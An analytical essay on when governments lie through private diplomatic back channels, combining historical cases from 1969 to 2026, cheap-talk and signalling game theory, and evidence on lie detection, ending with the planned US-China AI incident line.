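The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 was not a nuclear crisis, but Brezhnev used the hotline to claim that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which hid the plan to remove Amin. The highest Soviet leaders were behind the message. Minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show that the Politburo approved the draft on 29 December, and they list Brezhnev, the premier, the foreign and defence ministers and the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, among the recipients. The CPSU Central Committee's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* contains the text, which begins by completely rejecting Carter's assessment of events.

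Soviet forces, including Andropov's KGB, had killed Amin on 27 December in an assault on his palace. Four days later, Andropov, Gromyko and colleagues (1979), in *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan*, told the Soviet leadership that Amin's Afghan opponents had "organized an armed operation" against him, with broad popular support. The signatories knew this was false, and so did most of their readers. Historians usually look at secret papers to find out what a government really knew, but this one repeated the cover story.

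Carter could tell the message was false without secret papers. UPI reported at least 350 Soviet flights into Afghanistan since Christmas Day, and the Soviet army had taken control of Kabul. The leader who had supposedly invited the troops was dead. Carter had already complained to Brezhnev that Moscow had acted "without any previous discussions with us". He then restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay a vote on an arms control treaty. These were penalties for the invasion, and he would almost certainly have imposed them whatever Brezhnev had written.

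### The attack Beijing expected in 1969

Recipients can also see deception where there isn't any. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. By summer, some American officials were speculating that Moscow might attack China's nuclear facilities, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2001). Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such an attack. Chinese leaders became convinced that the threat was real when they learned of these approaches, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

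The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and the two governments moved towards border talks. CCP Watch (2019), a much weaker source than the American documents, says that Mao Zedong and those around him feared the attack would come on the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators. When no attack came on 11 September, they expected it on 1 October, China's National Day, and then on 20 October. On 14 October the Communist Party's Central Committee advised China's leaders to leave Beijing.

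O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack* describes how Mao went to Wuhan and his deputy, Lin Biao, went to Suzhou. Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases. Soldiers and workers blocked runways at the main airports, and the authorities handed out weapons to shoot Soviet airmen as they landed. China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to the Center for Arms Control. The Soviet negotiators then arrived and began talks.

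O'Neill credits Nixon with preventing a Soviet attack through a warning that Kissinger gave the Soviet ambassador. He calls Kissinger secretary of state, a post Kissinger did not hold until 1973, and he assumes that Moscow had decided to attack. The simpler explanation is that Moscow used the threat of force to get China to negotiate, and stopped once China did. Mao may also have had domestic uses for a war scare during the Cultural Revolution. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* says that its translated Chinese documents give useful clues to his motives but no complete answers.

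Chinese fears had some basis, since the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. But once Chinese leaders suspected that the talks were a cover, a friendly Soviet message could not reassure them, because a government planning a surprise attack would send friendly messages too. Their precautions were also dangerous, because a Soviet officer watching China disperse its army and ready its nuclear weapons could reasonably have wondered whether China was about to strike first.

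### Were the Iran talks a cover for the strikes?

In spring 2025 American and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of talks on Iran's nuclear programme, with Oman as mediator, and planned a sixth for 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. On 19 June the White House said that President Donald Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and three days later American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. In 2026 strikes again began during talks.

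The main evidence that the talks were a deliberate cover is the timing. After the first attack, Israeli officials also told reporters that Trump had only pretended to oppose it in public, to keep Iran off its guard. But they had an interest in suggesting that Washington had supported them. There is also evidence against a deliberate cover. Trump had given Iran a deadline of about 60 days, and Israel attacked just after it expired. On 12 June he said publicly that an Israeli strike might well happen, and the United States had already begun moving staff out of its embassy in Baghdad. Both actions would have been unwise if the United States was using the talks to lull Iran.

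A leader can negotiate sincerely, lose patience and then use force, or let an ally use it. The June 2025 statement about two weeks looks more like misdirection, although an attack on the third day was literally "within two weeks". Without records of what American officials intended, the wider charge that the talks themselves were a trick remains unproven for both years.

The attacks damaged diplomacy in any case. After June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and demanded guarantees against further attack before it would negotiate again. It eventually returned to talks, but strikes began during those too. Iranian leaders now have better grounds than Mao had for treating an offer of talks as a warning of attack.

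### Why exposed lies are a poor guide to how common lying is

| Case | What the recipient heard | Did the sender know it was false? | Did the messenger know? | What settled or exposed it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1969 | Moscow wanted border talks | No, the offer seems to have been sincere | Not applicable | Talks opened and no attack came | Evacuation and a nuclear alert |
| Cienfuegos, 1970 | Moscow still kept to the 1962 understanding | Probably knew it was misleading | Unknown | U-2 photographs | Brief standoff, some lost trust |
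| Afghanistan, 1979 | The Afghan government had invited Soviet troops | Yes, it hid the plan to remove Amin | No human messenger | The airlift and Amin's death | Little beyond the cost of invading |
| Kargil, 1999 | Sharif knew nothing of an incursion | The army did | Disputed | Fighting and intercepted talk | A war and a failed peace process |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Kyiv was planning a "dirty bomb" | Unclear | Unclear | Nuclear inspectors | Very little |
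| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Talks were continuing | Disputed | Unknown | The strikes | Less inspection and much less trust |

This table is not a representative sample of private messages between governments, because people remember these episodes for what went wrong or seemed about to. When an assurance is true, usually nothing happens, and few historians write about that. For example, Robert Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles was true, but while it was secret, a list of known private messages from the missile crisis would have included Khrushchev's lies but not the promise.

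Successful deceptions are also missing from the historical record. The Americans took 30 years to learn of the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, and nobody knows how many similar secrets are still in closed archives or were never written down.

Known cases can greatly overstate how often leaders lie in private. Suppose that governments send 1,000 private assurances and 50 of them are false. If half of the false ones come to light and historians write about only one in a hundred of the true ones, the record will contain 25 lies and about ten true assurances. Roughly seven in ten known assurances would then be lies, although only one in twenty of all the assurances was false. Known cases could also understate lying if governments hide most of their lies successfully. To measure how often leaders lie in private, researchers would have to choose the messages without knowing how each story ended.

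## When does it pay to lie through a trusted channel?

We can't tell from known cases how often leaders lie in private, but game theory can help work out when they have a reason to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that governments know things about their own strength and intentions that their rivals don't, and can often gain by misrepresenting them. A back channel does little to prevent this, because a false message is as easy to send as a true one and almost nobody hears it.

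### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. In the original model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then does something that affects them both. The receiver understands what the sender wants and allows for it when interpreting the message.

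Suppose a government knows how serious a threat to its border is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every level equally likely, and an ally must decide how many battalions to send. The ally wants the number to match the threat, and the government always wants 10 more. If the ally believed exact figures, the government would add 10 to each, so the ally can't rely on them. Two vaguer messages can still work: the government says "low" when the threat is below 30, and the ally sends 15 battalions; otherwise it says "high", and the ally sends 65. A government facing a threat of 25 would like 35 battalions, and since 15 is closer to that than 65, it tells the truth. But if the government always wanted at least 25 extra battalions, the ally could learn nothing from its messages.

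Sobel and Crawford prove that in their model the sender can do no better than to report only the range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that the sender can reveal everything if the two sides have the same interests, and that talk conveys nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

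A denial of a secret deployment is almost useless as evidence, even between governments that share many other interests. Whether or not a government is deploying missiles, it wants its rival to believe that it isn't. It will issue the same denial either way, so the recipient can't use the denial to tell whether missiles are being deployed.

### Signals, indices and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis considered the problem from the observer's side and distinguished signals from indices. Any government can easily send a signal, whether or not it means it. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes an index as behaviour that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. In 1962 Khrushchev's assurances were signals, and the layout of the launch sites was an index.

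Snyder treats this as the distinction that scholars now draw between cheap talk and costly signals. A costly signal is an act or statement that would require too great a sacrifice from a sender who did not mean it. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge each other's intentions, describes two kinds of sacrifice: spending resources that the state cannot recover, and severely limiting its own future choices. However large the sacrifice, it must deter liars in particular. Letting American inspectors into the port of Mariel in September 1962, for example, would have required little of Khrushchev and Castro if they had nothing to hide, but would have been ruinous if they were unloading missiles.

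The two distinctions are not quite the same, because an index need not require any sacrifice. A person's tone and composure require none, but most people find them hard to fake, so a listener reasonably treats them as evidence. An unwitting messenger's manner can show a listener what the messenger believes, but not what his government is doing. Governments can also plant false indices, as the Soviet crews did when they parked tractors and harvesters on deck.

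Some claims are easier to lie about than others. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that the receiver can verify, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A claim can move along this continuum even if its wording stays the same. The denial of missiles in Cuba was nearly cheap talk while clouds and diplomatic caution kept the U-2s away, but it became verifiable on 14 October.

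### Why governments are sometimes honest in private

One reason rivals can believe each other's private messages is that governments want to be believed next time. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other indefinitely, over issues that matter more to them at some times than at others. If a state is caught bluffing over an issue it hardly cares about, others are less likely to believe it over one it cares about a great deal. Sartori concludes that in the near future a state caught bluffing communicates less effectively and is less likely to get what it wants. A reputation for honesty therefore makes honest communication possible, even though a false message is as easy to send as a true one.

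A sender's fear of the recipient's reaction can also make a message believable. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany moved no troops and made no public commitment, but the Russians believed the warning. A Russian diplomat wrote that his government abandoned the idea of declaring war on Austria because of it.

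*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses this exchange to explain how words alone can be informative. A state that receives a threat can give in or refuse, but it can also arm, look for new allies, stop cooperating on other matters or strike first. A government that did not mean its threat would be foolish to risk these responses, so the recipient learns something from the fact that the sender did.

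A private threat that the recipient only half believes can be as effective as a public threat that it fully believes, because the private one is less humiliating to obey. Kurizaki (2007) points out in *Efficient Secrecy* that secrecy protects leaders from punishment at home if they back down.

These arguments are mostly about threats, and Trager's and Kurizaki's give little reason to believe assurances. An insincere sender might hesitate to make a threat because it alarms the recipient, but a government preparing something hostile wants the recipient calm, which an assurance helps achieve. In Trager's model, a state determined to fight may act as if it has no intention of fighting, because a warned rival would probably prepare. It may do so even when revealing its determination would have made the other side give in without a war. Trager's states hide their intentions by keeping quiet, while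 Khrushchev issued denials, but both aimed to catch a rival unprepared.

That leaves Sartori's argument about reputation as the main reason to believe an assurance. A government that values its reputation tells the truth about small things so that others will believe it about large ones, but a patient deceiver would do the same.

### Saving the lie for the highest stakes

A double agent who feeds the enemy nothing but lies soon loses the enemy's trust. During the Second World War, British intelligence therefore let the German agents it controlled send home much accurate information, then used the trust they had earned to mislead Hitler about the D-Day landings. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons as examples of the same problem. Using a means of surprise may reveal it, so its owner must decide whether to risk it now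 or save it for something more important.

Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns the most, an average of $8.25, but a player who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy in his main model is also to wait until the stakes reach a certain level and then act.

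Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) extended the model to cyber weapons and published the equations in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They define a resource's persistence as the chance that it will still work next year if unused, and its stealth as the chance that it will still work next year if used. In one of their examples, each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, a payoff next year is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 10 per cent, the owner should use the resource at once, however low the stakes. If persistence is 100 per cent, the owner should wait for stakes of 4 or higher.

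A back channel resembles a resource with very low stealth, because the recipient will probably stop trusting it after discovering one serious lie. If stealth is zero and persistence is 100 per cent, Axelrod and Iliev's formula gives a threshold of five. But they point out that in international affairs the most important events matter far more than typical ones. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the resource's owner should wait for the 32. The recipient would then see a long run of honest messages and then a lie about the most important question.

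Axelrod also warned that leaders tend to become overconfident about predicting their opponents just as the stakes get large. A government learns an opponent's habits mostly from minor events, in which the opponent had good reason to behave normally. Sherman Kent's analysts made this kind of mistake about Khrushchev. Axelrod also thought better observation technology might increase the potential for deception, presumably because an observer who can watch an opponent's routine closely comes to rely on that routine.

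The model fits the Cuban case imperfectly. It assumes that the deceiver doesn't control the stakes, but Khrushchev raised them himself by sending the missiles. There is no evidence that he had been saving the Bolshakov channel for a major deception, and in 1961 he seems to have wanted it for ordinary business. Real channels can also stop working when governments recall messengers or leaders lose office. Axelrod notes that if a resource might decay in any year, regardless of events, its owner has more reason to use it early in a long peace.

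### Working out the sender's choice

A double agent is useful to the side that controls him mainly for deception, but a back channel is also useful for honest messages, and a government that lies through it may lose that use. A simple calculation compares the expected gain from lying with the value of keeping the channel. Let *S* be the sender's gain if the lie holds for long enough, and *p* the chance that it does. If the recipient exposes the lie too early, the sender gains nothing and loses *C*. The channel is worth *v* to the sender in each later period in which it still works, and *d* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the sender gives to each period relative to the one before it.

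Suppose that the sender will lose the channel even if the lie succeeds, because the truth will come out eventually. Khrushchev was in this position, since he planned to reveal the missiles himself in November. An honest sender keeps the channel, which is worth *dv* in the next period, *d*²*v* in the one after and so on. These add up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). Lying therefore pays when

*pS* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *dv*/(1 − *d*).

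With *v* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the channel is worth 18. If early exposure carries a penalty of 5, the sender's choice depends on the gain and the chance of success.

| Gain (*S*) | Chance that the lie holds (*p*) | Expected payoff from lying | Value of the channel | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 18 | Stay honest |
| 40 | 0.7 | 26.5 | 18 | Lie |
| 40 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 18 | Stay honest |

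The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter. When *p* is 0.7, lying benefits the sender once the gain exceeds about 28. A sender could tell the truth a hundred times when the gain is below that threshold and lie the next time, when it is above, without any change of character or policy.

Trust makes this worse, because a recipient who trusts a channel is slower to check its messages, which raises *p*. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 6 to the expected payoff from the small lie and 18 to the payoff from the large one. Trust also raises *v*, because it makes the channel more useful for honest business. But when a single crisis becomes more important, *S* rises and *v* does not. A trusted channel is therefore least reliable when the sender has most to gain from a false belief, which is often when the recipient most wants to rely on it.

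In this calculation, if the gain is 40 and *p* is 0.7, the recipient could make honesty the sender's better option by raising the penalty for exposure from 5 to more than 33 or by reducing *p* to about 0.5 through better checking. The penalty matters only if the recipient catches the lie in time, whereas better checking makes that more likely and also denies the sender the gain. Aircraft could check claims about missile sites, but many claims about AI systems would be much harder to check.

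Checking deters a lie only if the sender expects to be checked. A sender acts on its own estimate of *p*, so a leader who thinks a lie has a 70 per cent chance of going undetected will tell it even if the true figure is 30 per cent. A government that keeps its best surveillance secret will therefore prevent fewer lies, though it may catch more of them.

Two changes to the assumptions make lying more attractive. First, leaders may not expect the relationship to last, perhaps because they expect to lose office or go to war. If *d* falls to 0.5, the channel is worth only 2, and even the small lie is worth telling. Second, the lie may never come out. If the sender loses the channel only when the lie fails, the expected loss falls from 18 to 5.4, just below the small lie's payoff of 5.5, so the small lie is again worth telling.

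### How much should a denial change the recipient's mind?

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is secretly deploying missiles. Suppose also that governments that are deploying missiles deny it 90 per cent of the time, and governments that are not always deny it. In 100 such situations, 18 of the 20 governments deploying missiles would deny it, as would all 80 of the others. Since 18 of the 98 denials would be false, a denial should lower the agency's estimate only from 20 per cent to 18.4 per cent.

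Suppose the agency sends an aircraft that spots nine out of ten deployments and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls to 2.4 per cent. A recipient who was willing to pay for the flight before the denial should still be willing to pay for it afterwards.

Trust can lead a president to overrate a denial. If he believes that a rival leader would hardly ever lie to him personally, he might think that only 10 per cent of deployers would send him one. By the same arithmetic, a denial would then lower his estimate to 2.4 per cent, just as the reconnaissance flight would, and he would see little reason to order the flight.

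Repetition should not reassure him much either. The Kennedy administration received at least seven Soviet assurances in six weeks, but they were not independent evidence, because they all reflected one government's decision about what to say. A government that has denied something once will nearly always deny it again, so the later assurances added almost nothing. Even seven independent denials would have reduced an estimate of 20 per cent only to about 11 per cent.

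A refusal to deny is more informative than a denial. In this example, only guilty governments refuse. Real governments sometimes decline to answer on principle, so a refusal doesn't prove guilt, but it should still make the recipient think guilt is more likely. The Americans probably learned more from Vorontsov's refusal in October 1970 to answer about a Cuban base than from his note in August.

### What else might keep a leader honest?

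The sender's calculation counts only the loss of one channel, but a serious lie could damage other dealings too. In Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, states bargaining over two issues at once can learn from each other's free messages. Trager also argues that a threat over one issue can cause a breach across the whole relationship, and an exposed lie might well do the same. This wider damage could easily change the result. If the large lie also put at risk other dealings worth 10 to the sender, the total loss would be 28, and the sender would do better to be honest.

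The damage from lying through a back channel has often been modest. The Kennedys kept dealing with Dobrynin after 1962, and Nixon still wanted a summit after the quarrel over Cienfuegos. Two governments that can destroy each other need to keep talking, so neither can convincingly threaten to cut the other off for lying.

Scholars also disagree about how much a government's past behaviour shapes what others expect of it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), found statistically that past actions are closely connected to later disputes, even in different circumstances. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. This debate is mainly about a reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to fight, so it doesn't show how much a reputation for honesty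 is worth.

Leaders expect to deal with each other again, which is a reason to keep *d* high in the calculation. But they may not need the same channel to do it, so a liar stands to lose only the difference in value between this channel and the next best one. Moscow, for example, still had Dobrynin after it lost Bolshakov.

According to Trager, Jervis suggested that some leaders may be reluctant to lie on moral grounds, or because a state that benefits from the international system wants to preserve some basic honesty in it. Axelrod answers that the morality of deception depends on the relationship, but adds that deception makes the relationship more hostile. A leader who believes he is protecting an ally from invasion will probably not find a lie hard to justify.

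Shared interests are a better reason for honesty. Trager gives the example of a job applicant asked how many hours he has flown. If the better-paid job is flying the plane, an inexperienced applicant has a strong reason to tell the truth, because he would be on board if it crashed. Nuclear rivals are in a similar position when both want to avoid war. Much more was at stake on 27 October 1962 than in September, yet Robert Kennedy's private offer to Dobrynin was mostly honest. A false promise about the Jupiters might have gained him a few months, but a misunderstanding that night could have killed millions on both sides.

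High stakes make a channel unreliable only when the sender would gain from having a lie believed. A government may have strong reasons to tell a rival the truth about an accident that threatens them both, but also to lie through the same messenger about a weapon it is hiding.

The recipient can sometimes reduce the temptation to lie by dividing an agreement into stages. Axelrod suggests designing treaties so that the stakes are roughly equal at each stage, as in a phased withdrawal of troops. Neither side then reaches a point where one successful deception would be worth more than the rest of the agreement.

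## How common are private lies between leaders, and can recipients spot them?

Game theory can show when a lie would benefit a leader, but not how often leaders lie. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), expected to find many cases of statesmen and diplomats lying to each other, but he had to work hard to find any. His chapter on lies between states contains almost every case he identified, and bluffs in bargaining were especially scarce. He concluded that governments seldom lie to each other, and that leaders seem more likely to lie to their own people, particularly in democracies that start wars of choice.

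The Christian Science Monitor's review of John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* gives two of his reasons for thinking that leaders rarely lie to each other. Citizens tend to believe their own leaders, but foreign governments tend not to, so a lie is less likely to work abroad. Governments also judge their rivals mainly by military capabilities, which are easier to check than intentions. The United States Studies Centre's review, *What lies beneath*, finds this logic reasonably strong but expects other scholars to challenge the claim that such lies are rare.

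Mearsheimer used historical cases to illustrate his arguments and left systematic testing to others. He listed lies but had no count of all the assurances governments gave each other, so he could not work out what share were false.

His definition also keeps the list short. He counts as a lie any statement that the speaker knows or suspects is false, and any arrangement of true facts meant to imply something false. He excludes concealment (keeping quiet about a fact) and spinning (stressing convenient facts and playing down the rest). In his view, leaders who want to deceive another country usually prefer these two and lie only as a last resort. Lies could therefore be rare even if deception is common. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, the Soviet note of August 1970 about Cuba might be a lie by implication or only spin. Because the list is short, classifying a few such cases differently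 would change the total a lot.

### Lies that nobody found out about

A lie to the public is on the record, and journalists and opposition politicians have strong reasons to expose it, while a private lie has few witnesses, and the deceived government may prefer to keep quiet. If leaders told 100 lies of each kind, and half of the public ones but only a tenth of the private ones came to light, a historian would find 50 public lies and 10 private ones. The historian might then conclude that leaders lied to their own people five times as often. Mearsheimer may still be right that leaders lie more often to their own people than to each other, but he could have found the same pattern if he were wrong.

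Any count of exposed lies is a minimum. A count of 20 private lies would mean a true total of 25 if historians had discovered 80 per cent of all such lies, and 200 if they had discovered 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it probably varies a great deal between countries, because some have opened their archives and others haven't.

Newer research suggests that bad faith, at least, is more common than Mearsheimer's short list implies. *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025) describes a book by Eric Min, who compiled data on 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Min distinguishes sincere talks from insincere ones, in which a government negotiates to deflect pressure, blame the other side or gain time to rearm. He argues that insincere talks have become more common since 1945 because outsiders now press governments to negotiate regardless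 of what is happening on the battlefield. He also found that after talks fail, the fighting tends to go better for the country that was the target of the war.

That pattern would make sense if the target had used the talks to regroup, though a country caught unprepared might recover anyway. The governments Min studied were already at war, so they had little trust left to lose. A delegation can also stall for months without saying anything false, so Min and Mearsheimer could both be right.

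Another of the political scientist Robert Trager's projects might make a better estimate possible. For a 2017 book on diplomacy, he listed every security-related demand, offer and assurance by the other European powers recorded in British Foreign Office papers between 1900 and the outbreak of war in 1914. Anne Sartori describes the list in her review of the book in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020). Trager wanted to study how statements change beliefs, but his list could also be used to study deception because it includes assurances recorded at the time, whether or not they later proved false. A historian could take a random sample of the assurances, check the sender's own archives for what its leaders knew, and work out how many were honest. This would be slow, and the estimate would apply to Europe before 1914.

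### How private threats affected the White House

The evidence is better on how much private statements influence the people who receive them. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to the city. They collected 3,977 State Department documents to capture what Soviet officials said in private, 10,715 translations of public statements, and 3,726 White House documents. They read about 1,900 passages and marked those that expressed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin, or an American belief in it. Then they trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also listed 91 hostile acts reported in the *New York Times*, 81 of which involved stopping or detaining military convoys.

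They then estimated how one more threat or hostile act changed the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. The table gives the long-run effects, after allowing for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

| One additional signal | Counting all Soviet statements | Counting only senior officials' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | +11.9% | +11.6% |
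| Private threat | +1.6% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | −0.6% | +2.8% |

The estimated effect of public threats is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Private threats had a clearer but still small effect. The White House produced about two and a half documents of this kind in an average week, and a private threat from a senior Soviet official added about an eighth of a document.

Katagiri and Min think public statements are less persuasive because they address several audiences at once. For the same reason, a rival can misread even dramatic acts. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show Moscow its resolve. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

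The Berlin study can't show whether the White House was right to believe what it heard, because a bluff could have caused as much concern as a genuine threat. The study also covers threats, not the assurances that a government planning a surprise would send. Finally, a tense week in Berlin could have produced both Soviet threats and American worry without the threats causing the worry. However, Katagiri and Min got broadly similar results when they compared each week's threats with the following week's documents.

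The study also largely misses the Bolshakov channel, which was busiest in those years. The private statements it uses come from State Department files, mostly cables from Bonn, Moscow and Berlin, and Robert Kennedy took no notes of his meetings with Bolshakov.

### What British officials concluded from private talks

Trager found a much larger role for conversation. *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (Trager 2017) uses the Confidential Print, a collection of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. His team counted conclusions that people in the British government drew about Austria-Hungary, France, Germany or Russia between 1855 and July 1914, each recorded with the reason for it (*The Inference Dataset*, appendix, 2017). About half of these conclusions came from diplomatic encounters, according to *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*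 (Trager 2016). Far fewer came from military evidence such as new weapons.

One such conclusion dates from 1859, when Austria and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia had forces facing each other near their border. Diplomats suggested that both sides pull back. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont pull back first, and the British ambassador in Vienna reported that he had "not the smallest hope" of a compromise. None was reached, and Austria went to war that spring.

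In Katagiri and Min's Berlin study, a single act had a much larger effect than a single statement, while Trager found that British officials drew more of their conclusions from words overall. These results are compatible because governments rarely do anything as striking as blocking a convoy, and the Berlin data contain only 91 hostile acts in six years. Diplomats talk every day, so their conversations can supply most of a government's conclusions even if each one changes its views only slightly.

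Trager's figure of one half is probably too high for governments as a whole. Sartori points out that Foreign Office officials may have been more likely to write about what reached them through diplomatic channels, while their military colleagues wrote about military matters. Officials also wrote to impress their superiors and to win arguments, and may not have known exactly why they held their beliefs. Todd Hall, another reviewer in Maddux and colleagues, adds that European diplomats of the period shared rules and expectations that others, such as the early Bolsheviks, did not. This makes it risky to apply the results to nuclear rivals who distrust each other's whole system of government.

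As in Berlin, Trager's data include conclusions whether or not they were correct. If a Russian minister had deceived the ambassador and the ambassador had believed him, the data would record the exchange as successful communication.

### Can a leader tell by looking?

Some scholars think meeting in person helps. Marcus Holmes argues that face-to-face diplomacy conveys intentions particularly well because it engages psychological and neurological processes that a written message does not. He leaves open what a diplomat should do when the other person seems insincere but the rest of the evidence suggests otherwise.

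In a more cautious 2012 article on what they called the personal touch, Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed that leaders treat their impressions of each other as evidence of sincerity and act on them. In one of their cases, Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev, with good reason. In another, Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938 mistakenly thinking that he could rely on Hitler's word. These two cases give no reason to think that leaders' impressions are reliable.

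In laboratory research, people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 people who had tried to do so without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe people.

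At those rates, a leader's impression of an envoy should barely change an estimate of whether he is lying. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a visiting envoy is lying about missiles. After the president meets him, the estimate should fall to about 18 per cent if the president thinks he is honest, or rise to about 23 per cent if the president thinks he is lying. A reliable reconnaissance flight that found nothing would cut the estimate to 2.4 per cent.

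Diplomacy differs from the laboratory in ways that could make lies easier or harder to spot. Leaders may know each other for years, while the people in these experiments were mostly judging strangers. A lie about nuclear weapons may be harder to tell calmly than one told for a psychologist. But senior officials have long practice in hiding what they think. Even Gromyko, one of the most experienced diplomats of his time, did not notice on 18 October 1962 that President Kennedy already knew about the missiles.

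Experimenters, unlike leaders, know who lied in every case. A leader learns only of the lies he catches and some that come to light later. He can easily overestimate how good he is at spotting liars, because he never hears about many of the lies he missed.

Leaders also disbelieve people who are telling the truth. Mearsheimer argues that Saddam Hussein was telling the truth when he said, before the American invasion of 2003, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later claimed that he had been bluffing to deter Iran, but Mearsheimer finds no evidence for this in their report. Even a gesture that harms the leader making it can fail to convince. Holmes gives the example of Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who visited Israel in 1977 and lost his foreign minister and Egypt's membership of the Arab League over it. Israeli defence officials worried that the visit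 was a trick, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace.

### When the messenger believes it

Both sides of this argument assume that the person speaking knows whether the message is true. Dobrynin did not know about the missiles when he denied them to Robert Kennedy, and Bolshakov probably didn't either. A perfect judge of sincerity would have found Dobrynin sincere and drawn the wrong conclusion about Cuba. The better people are at spotting liars, the more a deceiving government gains by choosing a messenger who doesn't know the truth.

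Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance of a secret deployment, and that the recipient can always tell when a messenger is lying. If deceiving governments used uninformed messengers half the time, a sincere denial would cut the recipient's estimate to about 11 per cent. If they always used them, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent, and the ability to spot lies would not help the recipient.

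A good personal reputation has the same weakness. The British diplomat Harold Nicolson, whom Trager quotes, believed that professional diplomats once kept a shared estimate of one another's characters. That would help a recipient judge whether an ambassador was likely to lie, but not whether an honest ambassador's own government had lied to him. In that case, his good reputation would make the false message more convincing.

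A meeting can still reveal how much the messenger knows. Someone who has only instructions may avoid detailed questions, or be unable to say how he knows that his assurance is true. Dobrynin's evasions on 23 October 1962 showed Robert Kennedy how little the ambassador knew. Questioning him in September might have been more useful, but Kennedy had no photographs then to prompt him to try.

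## What AI crisis channels exist or are planned?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Each government gave the line about one sentence when it announced the deal, and in mid-November American officials still described it as something the two sides had agreed to create. There is more evidence on how the two countries have used their older crisis lines, and it isn't encouraging.

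### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to want them partly to steady the whole relationship, a purpose climate talks had once served. A Sandia National Laboratories report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), calls the results modest.

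That November, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of shared policy did not set up a line for messages. Official talks on AI then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any.

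President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not mention incidents or a crisis line.

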